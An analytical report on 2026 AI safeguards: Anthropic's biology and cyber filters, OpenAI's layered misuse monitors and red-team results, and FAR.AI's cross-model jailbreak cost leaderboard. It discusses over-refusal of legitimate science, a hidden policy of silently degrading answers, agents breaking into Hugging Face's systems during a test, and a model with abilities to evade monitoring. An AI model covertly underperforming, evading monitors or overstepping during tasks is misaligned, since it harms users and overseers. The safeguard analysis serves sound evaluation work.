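Fable 5's biology filter was much less precise than its cybersecurity filter. When the model launched in June 2026, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, even those unrelated to weapons. In August, the company retrained the filter and cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, but it did not report in its announcement how many dangerous requests the new filter misses.

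### Why Anthropic widened the filter

Anthropic designed its earlier biology filters mainly to keep novices from recreating known weapons. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that the company considered this enough for models such as Claude Opus 4, which it says were far too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. For Fable 5, Anthropic kept the narrow weapons filter and added a much broader one.

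At launch, Anthropic said it no longer relied on the narrow filter alone because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with high-risk research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. One of its tests involved adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but without the public safeguards, had to predict which modified viruses would still assemble a working shell. Using reasoning alone, it outperformed specialised protein software on unpublished data that it could not have memorised. Making these predictions is a simple step in designing a gene therapy, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

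Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models sets two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make known weapons, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached it. A model reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not reach the higher threshold, but called this conclusion "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

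The strongest evidence that the model was close came from an exercise in protecting crops against an engineered fungus. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in language models and had 16 hours to produce a plan using Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

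Six teams are too few to show that generalists do better than specialists with the model. If both kinds of team were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five. But even equal performance would be worrying, because specialists would normally have an advantage on their own subject. All the teams had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how large that advantage would have been without it.

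Other tests showed clear limits to the model's abilities. When five teams planned a catastrophic biological attack on paper, every plan had critical gaps. The model rarely came up with new approaches and sometimes carried out plans even after noticing their flaws. Anthropic also had no laboratory results showing whether the model's biological designs would work. The broad filter was therefore a precaution against help the model might be able to give.

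### What the launch filter cost

Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback of any kind, but that figure is consistent with biologists losing almost all access. If 2% of sessions concerned biology and every one of them fell back, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

Some of the blocked questions were plainly harmless. beSpacific's *Anthropic’s Ambitious Claims Versus Reality* cites reports from The Verge that Fable 5 often redirected basic questions, such as what mitochondria are and how mRNA vaccines work. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* adds that some sessions stopped mid-task.

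The filter hinders drug researchers much more than students asking about mitochondria, whose questions Opus 4.8 can answer well. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of their work about tenfold, and nine of their 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates for drug design. Researchers elsewhere who used Fable 5 had to do such work with the weaker Opus 4.8.

The filter also made Fable 5 harder to evaluate. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer. Evaluators who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with the other model's work. If Fable 5 scored 90% on the questions it answered, and a fifth of the questions went to Opus 4.8, which scored 70% on them, these evaluators would report 86% as Fable 5's score.

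Users can set off a filter without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for the newer Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, explains that the filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results. If a filter moves the conversation to a weaker model, the conversation stays there until the user switches back, and the same text may then trigger the filter again. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those stopped by the biology filter. It says that charging for them disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

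Programmers have similar complaints about the cybersecurity filter. In *Fuck your AI safeguards*, Õunapuu (2026) describes asking Claude Code to look for simple security problems in a product he was developing. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. He finished the repair with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. Anthropic's help page lists finding flaws in source code and writing secure code as permitted uses, so this looks like a false positive, although he doesn't give the exact request or model. But he also wanted to test whether published exploits would work against his own services, and Anthropic blocks that kind of work on purpose.

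His complaint that criminals can simply use models without safeguards is strongest where those models are good enough for the job. Anthropic can also lose customers by blocking legitimate work. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

### The hidden restriction on AI development

At launch, Fable 5 also restricted requests about building frontier AI, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large language models. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar dangers without comparable safeguards.

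Users could not see this restriction working. Anthropic planned to keep answering with Fable 5 instead of switching to another model, but to make the answers less useful by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals or applying a small amount of additional training. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. On a service with 10 million requests a day, that would be 3,000 requests a day.

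Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the restriction in a paragraph of its 319-page system card, and that protests began within hours of the release. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly says the documentation omitted the restriction, though users would have had to read the long system card to learn of it. The policy researcher Dean Ball called the restriction "shockingly hostile", according to *Anthropic reverses course on hidden AI restrictions following developer backlash*.

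Anthropic apologised, made the restriction visible, and updated the system card two days after the launch. Users of its apps can now see when a flagged request switches to an Opus model, and developers using the API receive a reason for the refusal. The restriction remains, and Anthropic later added a similar one to Opus 5.5.

Hiding a filter's interventions from users can make it harder to attack, because people can't easily tell which wordings get past it, but it makes every false positive worse. Without a notice, users don't know to rephrase the request, choose another model or report the mistake. They may unknowingly build on weakened code, and a researcher may publish a false measurement of what the model can do. The developer also loses the complaints that would help it correct the filter.

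### The August revision

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose a broad filter so that it could release the model weeks or months earlier. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. After experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes, Anthropic produced new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

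Users can now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or teach them biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors and nurses can get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

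The 85% reduction comes from Anthropic's own testing across its products. Its effect on all fallbacks depends on how many of them concern biology:

fall in all fallbacks = 85% × biology's share of fallbacks before the change.

An 85% cut in biology fallbacks would reduce total fallbacks by 34% in a product where biology accounted for 40% of them, and by 8.5% in one where it accounted for 10%. Most users of a programming tool could therefore notice almost no change. Axios gave the same 85% figure when it covered Anthropic's September releases, so it was probably referring to the August improvement rather than a second cut of the same size.

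Counting false positives can also understate the burden on scientists. Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on content outside the restricted subjects. Virology is a restricted subject, so blocking an honest vaccine researcher is intended behavior and doesn't count as a false positive. A filter could therefore block every virologist who used it and still have a false positive rate of zero. Anthropic justifies charging for blocked biology requests partly by citing that category's low false positive rate, but that rate excludes legitimate virology requests that are blocked.

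### Why the reduction cannot show that the filter is adequate

Suppose the launch filter sent 100,000 biology requests a day to the weaker model, including all 200 that were dangerous. Anthropic could then have replaced it with either of two filters.

| Filter | Fallbacks a day | Dangerous requests caught | Dangerous requests missed | Fall in fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch filter | 100,000 | 200 | 0 | – |
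| Careful revision | 15,000 | 198 | 2 | 85% |
| Careless revision | 15,000 | 100 | 100 | 85% |

The careless revision misses fifty times as many dangerous requests as the other, but both would justify the same announcement. Even a filter that missed all 200 dangerous requests could reduce fallbacks by 85%, because those requests are such a small part of the total. The reduction measures how much less the filter interferes with users and is almost no evidence of how well it protects against dangerous requests.

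Anthropic reports that the retrained classifier became better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones, which would let it block fewer requests without missing more of the ones it should catch. But Anthropic's diagram of the change shows a smaller safety margin, so the filter could do as well as before on plainly worded requests and still be easier to get around.

Anthropic could settle this by running the same set of disguised requests through the old and new filters and publishing both miss rates. It has published similar results for earlier classifiers. A low miss rate wouldn't be enough by itself, because a filter can easily achieve one by blocking nearly all biology.

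### When the text does not reveal the intent

The September 2026 threat report includes a request that would be difficult for any filter to classify. Someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The project would have altered the virus in ways that affected its ability to spread and evade the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. According to Ortutay, the company accepts that such research could "certainly" lead to better vaccines and treatments but says it could also make the virus more dangerous.

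The case did not involve Fable 5 or a Mythos model, so it isn't evidence of how well the new filter works. It does show the limits of judging a request by its content. What a classifier can learn about intent from a text depends on how much more likely a harmful user is to write it than a legitimate one:

odds of harmful intent after reading = odds before × (chance a harmful user writes this ÷ chance a legitimate user writes this).

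A harmful user might be a thousand times as likely as a legitimate one to send a clumsy request for a weapon, but the two might be equally likely to send a competent grant application. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so reading the application doesn't change the odds that the user is harmful. A larger classifier or a better constitution can't fix this, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two users apart.

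Ordinary medicine creates the same ambiguity. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that judges only content has to either help both the honest researcher and the skilled impostor or block them both.

### Identity checks and trusted access

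Information about the user can help identify legitimate work when the text of a request isn't enough. Anthropic planned from the start to give a small number of biologists access to Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry filters. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported in August that the company had enrolled the first participants in a programme it was setting up with the US government. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved organisations access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards for internal research and development.

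A separate Cyber Verification Program serves organisations that do legitimate defensive work. When Anthropic wrote its help page, members could use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, but not yet Opus 5.5.

Õunapuu objects that applicants must wait several business days, supply an identity card or passport, and lose any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. Losing the exemption matters to companies with trade secrets in their code, though the help page describes Opus 5 as compatible with zero data retention, so the terms may vary by model. For a programmer who needs to fix a flaw today, the wait alone may rule the programme out.

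Programmes for organisations also leave out people who don't belong to a suitable one, such as independent researchers, students working on their own and founders who haven't yet set up a company. Some of these people have good reasons to ask. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is narrower in one respect because it accepts only select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Anthropic is also experimenting with a less formal approach, in which its filters take account of "account trust signals". This could help people who can't join a programme, but the help page doesn't explain how someone earns that trust.

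How much verification reduces the risk depends on who applies. Suppose one in 1,000 people asking for advanced help with virology intends harm, and a programme admits 90% of the legitimate applicants but only 5% of the harmful ones. About one in 18,000 of those admitted would then intend harm. But if the harmful applicants work at real laboratories and pass as often as everyone else, the share stays at one in 1,000.

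This is a serious problem for the biology filter because Anthropic widened it partly out of concern about well-resourced groups, which are the most likely to have qualified scientists, a real institution and a plausible project. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. It also warns in its system card that a determined and sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting past the safeguards entirely, for example by stealing the model's weights.

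Verification still makes misuse harder to repeat and easier to trace. A company can limit a laboratory's access to an approved project, compare its requests with that project and contact the institution if they don't match. A scientist who loses access through an institution has more at stake than an anonymous user, who can open another account. These advantages depend on continued monitoring, because confirming someone's identity doesn't show what they will do with the answer.

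Someone also has to decide which projects deserve access. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Government involvement in Anthropic's life sciences programme could add expertise on biological threats that the company lacks. But it could also make researchers' access depend on Anthropic's relations with the US government, which broke down so badly in June that Fable 5 went offline for everyone.

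## GPT-6 Astra's layered monitors for biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI bases the strength of a model's safeguards on how dangerous it thinks the model could be. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity, the top level on its scale. OpenAI added several layers of monitoring to Astra and limited most of its hacking capabilities to approved users. It published test results for many of these layers, but most of the results come from its own testing.

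### High and Critical

The levels belong to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it uses to manage risks of severe harm.

| Subject | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | The model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without a person |
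| Cybersecurity | The model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |

OpenAI does not release a High model until it considers the risk "sufficiently minimized". It applies the same requirement to a Critical model during development, because such a model could cause damage before any customer uses it. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it released the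 model two days later.

The most direct evidence came from experiments on real software. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and let it run up to 64 subagents. Experts supervised the work for safety but gave no technical hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack against a version that lacked some of the browser's usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system in less than 12 hours.

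Results from Irregular, an outside security laboratory, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Rating the model Critical anyway was the cautious choice, since a lower rating would have called for weaker safeguards.

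A later test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports the rating. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both solved the institute's hardest simulated network, which its designers built without a planned way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the institute ran the models with their cybersecurity safeguards off, so the result doesn't show what a public user could do.

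OpenAI rated Astra High in biology, but the model's refusals made the rating harder to determine. Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the experts' 80%. However, it had refused many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. That adjustment probably overstates the model's knowledge, but without it, a developer could mistake refusals for a lack of knowledge and conclude that a model is too weak to need safeguards.

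### The attacks OpenAI planned for

OpenAI bases its cybersecurity assessment on three possible catastrophes: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asks how much Astra reduces the skill, time and money an attacker needs. It considers whole campaigns because an attacker can divide the work into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several sessions or accounts.

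For biology at the High level, OpenAI wrote three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It expects someone making a weapon to need help throughout a long project, so it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make the project slow and difficult, and tolerates an occasional miss.

There is less reason to tolerate a monitor's miss in cybersecurity than in biology. Someone who gets one good answer about a virus still has months of laboratory work ahead, but someone with one working exploit for common software can use it the same day and against many targets. OpenAI prioritizes jailbreaks that attackers can reuse widely, but it also tracks failures on a single task if they would enable an important step towards severe harm.

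Astra could also cause damage without anyone asking it to, so a separate monitor checks its reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised behaviour and can pause or end a task.

### A request on its way through the layers

A virologist with an ordinary account might ask Astra why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. The question is dual use because the same advice could help someone grow the virus for a weapon.

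The first layer is refusal training, in which OpenAI trained Astra to avoid giving high-risk help with biology, but a model can misjudge a question or be jailbroken. Training these refusals separately from the classifiers can keep the two layers from learning the same mistakes from the same examples, though OpenAI gives no figure for how often both fail together.

Activation classifiers may also run while Astra writes its answer, and they can pause the text before it reaches the virologist. OpenAI introduced these classifiers with GPT-5.6 and uses them for higher-risk cases.

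Every conversation also goes through a two-tier misuse monitor. The first tier is a set of fast topic classifiers, some based on activations, that determine only whether the content concerns a restricted subject. If any one of them flags the conversation, OpenAI passes it to the second tier. This catches more than a single classifier would, but it also sends more false alarms to the second tier. The virologist's question is obviously about biology, so it goes to the second tier.

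A slower model called a safety reasoner then decides where the answer belongs in a list of threats, and blocks it if the risk is too high. It works much like gpt-oss-safeguard, the OpenAI filter that reads a written policy. The safety reasoner enforces stricter rules than Astra's training does. OpenAI says it restricts, for example, troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment and, for users without special access, searching for software flaws on a large scale. A virologist may therefore get no answer even when Astra was willing to give one.

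Because the monitor's rules differ from those Astra was trained to follow, OpenAI can relax the monitor for a user it has checked without training a different model. But a jailbreak that defeats only the monitor will also give the user access to whatever Astra's training allows.

If the virologist keeps asking, the account may reach a risk threshold and go to a more thorough automated review, and in some cases to a human reviewer. OpenAI can then switch on Astra's more cautious refusals, for example, or close the account. It can also invite the virologist to apply for trusted access, which makes sense when an honest scientist's activity looks much like an attacker's.

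### What the refusal scores measure

OpenAI's most striking results come from a fixed set of jailbreaks. The company used automated attackers to write prompts that could defeat its earlier models, then tried the same prompts on Astra. The table shows these results alongside OpenAI's other tests of biology refusals and a test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

| Test | Layers tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
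|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cybersecurity jailbreaks refused | Model only | 59% | 91.5% |
| Stored jailbreaks for severe biological harm refused | Model only | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Safe answers to severe biology prompts | Model only | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Harmless biology prompts not wrongly refused | Model only | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Harmful biology requests refused, SecureBio | Model with safeguards | 66.2% | 82.9% |
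| Harmless biology requests allowed, SecureBio | Model with safeguards | 99% | 95.3% |

The rise from 10.3% to 98.2% exaggerates the improvement because of how OpenAI chose the prompts. Suppose two equally robust models each fail against 10% of 10,000 attacks, independently of each other. If a tester keeps only the 1,000 attacks that beat the older model and tries them on both, the older model will refuse none and the newer one about 900. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since GPT-5.6 Sol still refused 59% of the cybersecurity attacks, but it favours Astra in the same way. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts make its older models look worse than they are in ordinary use.

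Astra's own scores are more informative than the comparison. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, so it could not have scored so well just by memorising that attacker's methods. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers who adjusted their approach over several messages. Still, about one in 12 of the stored cybersecurity attacks got past its refusals.

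Resistance to jailbreaks can also improve while ordinary behaviour gets slightly worse. On cybersecurity conversations from real use, Astra's average safety score was 0.970, down from 0.983 for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a scale where 1 is perfectly safe. On realistic agentic tasks, which are closer to the attacks that worry OpenAI most, its score rose to 0.997 from Sol's 0.985.

OpenAI ran its refusal tests on the model without the classifiers and monitors that protect the public version, so an attack that succeeded in those tests might still fail against the whole system. It is hard to work out how often that would happen from separate scores for the model and the monitor. For example, if the monitor missed 15% of dangerous answers and its misses were independent of the model's, 1.3% of the stored cybersecurity attacks would get past both (8.5% × 15%). If the misses had a correlation of 0.3, the figure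 would be 4.3%. Testing the whole system on the same attacks would measure the rate directly.

### Testing the monitors

OpenAI tested its misuse monitor on deliberately difficult conversations. These included borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted to be sure the monitor caught, and synthetic examples of rare threats. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked them. In these tests, the safety reasoner performed about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI directed much of its new work for Astra at the model's own refusals, where its reported gains are also clearest.

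It gives some block rates from its tests of dots, a product launched later in September in which Astra works continuously as an agent. The safeguards blocked 92% of the exploit development and simulated attacks that OpenAI reserves for approved users. They blocked 85% of high-risk cybersecurity activity in the standard setup and 87.5% in dots.

Oddly, the more dangerous category had the lower rate, but the test may have been very small. The smallest test that could produce both percentages exactly has 40 cases, with 34 blocked in one setup and 35 in the other. At that size, an observed rate of 85% is consistent with a true rate between about 71% and 93%.

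SecureBio's test is especially useful because an outside organisation decided which requests the system should refuse and tested the model with its safeguards on. Astra missed 17.1% of the harmful requests, about half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, but refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, nearly five times as many as Sol. If one biology request in 1,000 were harmful and these rates held in real use, Astra would stop about 17 more harmful requests than Sol in every 100,000 biology requests, and about 3,700 more harmless ones. Everyday users may have far fewer harmless requests refused than this estimate suggests, since people who write such tests often choose harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

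SecureBio's 82.9% refusal rate is hard to compare with the 99.8% in OpenAI's own test because the two organisations used different requests and may disagree about which ones are dangerous. SecureBio also counted an answer as a refusal if a panel of models judged that it gave no real help. In its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers the system did give varied considerably in risk. Some of the misses may therefore matter very little, but the refusal rate does not show how many.

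### What the red teams found

OpenAI also hired four private organisations to attack the whole system. They looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden behaviour without making Astra much less capable, and none found one. They had an advantage over ordinary users because OpenAI told them which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt.

This is good evidence that such jailbreaks are not easy to find. It would be better if OpenAI had published how long the testers spent, since finding none in 5,000 hours is much stronger evidence than finding none in 50. The criteria for a successful jailbreak might also have excluded those that unlocked forbidden help but badly weakened the model, even though a weakened Astra could still be useful to an attacker with little skill.

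OpenAI's internal search found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. The automated attackers used in the search could read Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' private rules, neither of which is available to the public. One part of this effort used an estimated 200,000 hours on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, or about 23 years on a single chip. Old jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no successful exploits in a standard test.

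The company's public account of this testing lists no government body among the outside attackers. Britain's AI Security Institute examined Astra before its release, but its reported work concerned the model's behaviour and whether its reasoning could be monitored. The institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether the model did so. This work provides little evidence of how well the misuse filters would resist a criminal.

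### Daybreak and access for biologists

Astra's cybersecurity safeguards block a great deal of legitimate work by design. OpenAI runs a trusted access programme called Daybreak for people who defend computer systems. It still monitors members and blocks some of their requests, but a setting called Daybreak Blue lets them get help that the public cannot.

Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit with ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Its completion rate for simulated attacks on a company's defences rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Defenders use proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, to decide which flaws to repair first, so the ordinary safeguards block something they need.

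These figures measure usefulness rather than safety. They also imply that a criminal who took over an approved account could get a completed exploit demonstration about 38 times as often as with an ordinary account. OpenAI therefore gives Daybreak Blue only to individual members who turn on its strongest account security, and restricts access in high-risk jurisdictions.

Approved users still face restrictions. In a separate test of advanced cybersecurity requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of them, even with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI considers this a sign that the programme stays within its intended limits. Some of the other 96.5% may have been legitimate professional work, and the percentage does not separate those requests from the ones OpenAI was right to block.

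Both individuals and organisations can apply to Daybreak. The corresponding biology programme accepts only organisations, after checking the institution and its planned use, so the virologist in the earlier example would need an eligible employer.

OpenAI at first limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that its safeguards could also slow or stop unrelated work, including long agent tasks. Users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a flagged task run through the API stops, which could be much more disruptive for a business that has left an agent running overnight.

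### Who judged the safeguards sufficient

OpenAI made that judgement itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. For Astra, the group relied on an internal Safeguards Report, and the published system card contains only a summary of it.

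There are good reasons to keep parts of that report secret. A list of the monitor's weak points would help attackers, and a detailed account of how to build a biological weapon might too. OpenAI showed its biology scenarios to selected outside experts, who were able to criticise them.

Other readers cannot tell whether the tests cover the steps that the scenarios treat as most important. If a weapon project depended mainly on one difficult stage, a system that blocked 98% of all harmful requests could still fail at that stage. These readers also cannot follow the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that the remaining risk is low enough. Whether it is acceptable for one in 12 stored attacks to get past the model's refusals depends on how many the monitors then catch, how useful the answers are and how many capable attackers are trying. The summary does not combine these factors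 into an estimate of risk.

The process has had some effect on OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks after agents running one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These delays show that the company will slow some of its work for safety, but not that it stopped at the right point, and the people who decided also had a commercial interest in releasing the model.

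OpenAI could give readers more evidence by publishing the outside experts' conclusions without the dangerous details. It could also report how often the complete system failed at each stage of its scenarios, using neutral labels for the stages.

### What changed with GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology. In September, it had rated GPT-6 Sol, the previous version, only High for cybersecurity and given it the same safeguards as GPT-5.6. Eight weeks later, GPT-6.2 Sol needed the stricter protections that OpenAI had first built for Astra.

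Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both new models' refusals of high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks decline. He credits the company for reporting this plainly but considers the problem only partly fixed. Astra's 98.2% score in September therefore applies only to the version tested, and OpenAI has to achieve that resistance again with each release.

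SecureBio, an outside tester, reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that an early version of the model with its biology classifiers off refused only 2.1% of test requests for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Earlier models in the same condition had refused them all. Sometimes the new model replaced a dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and continued to help, but its advice could still have worked for the dangerous sequence.

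SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and a week later it received a new version that refused every request in the test, even without the classifiers. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so testing only those versions would have missed the fault.

The hidden fault would have mattered once someone got past the classifiers. If a jailbreak got 50 of 1,000 such requests past them, and the model then refused at the rates SecureBio measured, the early version would have answered 49 and the repaired version none. SecureBio adds that a developer may also turn classifiers off for trusted users, which leaves the model's own refusals as the main barrier if one of those users, or someone using a stolen account, asks for help with a weapon.

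## Independent comparisons of how hard safeguards are to break

Developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their own earlier models. OpenAI, for example, describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can show progress, but customers and governments can't use them to judge whether Astra is harder to break than Claude or Grok. A few outside organisations have therefore attacked several companies' models in the same way and measured the difficulty by the money or expert time needed, or by the share of attempts that succeed.

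### FAR.AI's test of four models

In July 2026 FAR.AI launched a ranking of safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) draws on 67 known attack techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. An attack usually combines several techniques, and these 67 allow more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI tested 1,500 of them, 1,000 drawn at random by software and 500 chosen by an experienced tester.

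The team tried the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests are for technical information that is dangerous in itself, and outside experts reviewed these. In the other half, the harmful aim is explicit. FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain.

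Trying every combination on every request would have taken more than two million conversations for the four models, so FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped any that worked on fewer than half of them. It tried the remaining combinations on 24 more requests, then tried those that passed again on all 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Average cost of finding one at random |
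|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 (estimated) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 (estimated) |

The tester's expertise made a large difference. The tester had not tailored the combinations to any model, but about 77% of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random combinations. Grok also answered 15 of the 180 undisguised technical requests at least once in ten tries, while Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one and Fable 5 answered none.

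These counts are probably too low. An answer counted as a success only if it passed automated checks for relevance and detail, and people who reviewed 600 answers found that the checks had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If that rate held throughout, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. Anthropic credited its sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the merged company that now makes Grok, did not respond to a request for comment.

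FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires developers to ensure that no known or easily found combination of these techniques reliably gets dangerous help in the five domains. Meeting the standard doesn't show that a model is secure. Failing it is more informative, because other companies already use the necessary protections and have described them publicly.

### How FAR.AI calculated the cost

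The figures of $58 and $278 come from a simple division:

average cost = money spent testing the model ÷ number of universal jailbreaks found.

They imply that FAR.AI spent roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be slight variations on the same idea. FAR.AI therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time until one works:

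cost of the first jailbreak ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination.

This attacker tests each combination on eight requests and makes about a hundred attempts with only the promising ones. The estimate also counts a near-duplicate as less than one full jailbreak, which raises the cost.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
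| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

The estimated cost depends on the method used. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok in the cyber domain at $24, about a ninth of the second estimate. It also says the $58 attack works in every domain, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The $58 is the average cost of a universal jailbreak that works in at least one domain.

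FAR.AI's claim that costs varied "over a hundredfold" compares an average from the first method with a lower limit from the second. By the second method alone, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok 4.5 in four domains, and FAR.AI found no difference in biology. The ranking stayed the same when FAR.AI varied its assumptions.

Filters outside the models probably explain much of this pattern. When FAR.AI sent the requests without a jailbreak, each of the four companies' systems blocked at least 80% of the biology requests before the model wrote anything. Fable 5's system blocked all the cyber requests at that stage, GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked most, and Grok's and Gemini's blocked none. But GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked almost no chemical requests that early and still withstood the attacks, so its other safeguards must have stopped them.

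### What finding nothing proves

A test that finds no jailbreak still sets a limit on how common jailbreaks can be. If each trial has a probability *p* of success, the chance of no success in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*pn*).

This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a success, one can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

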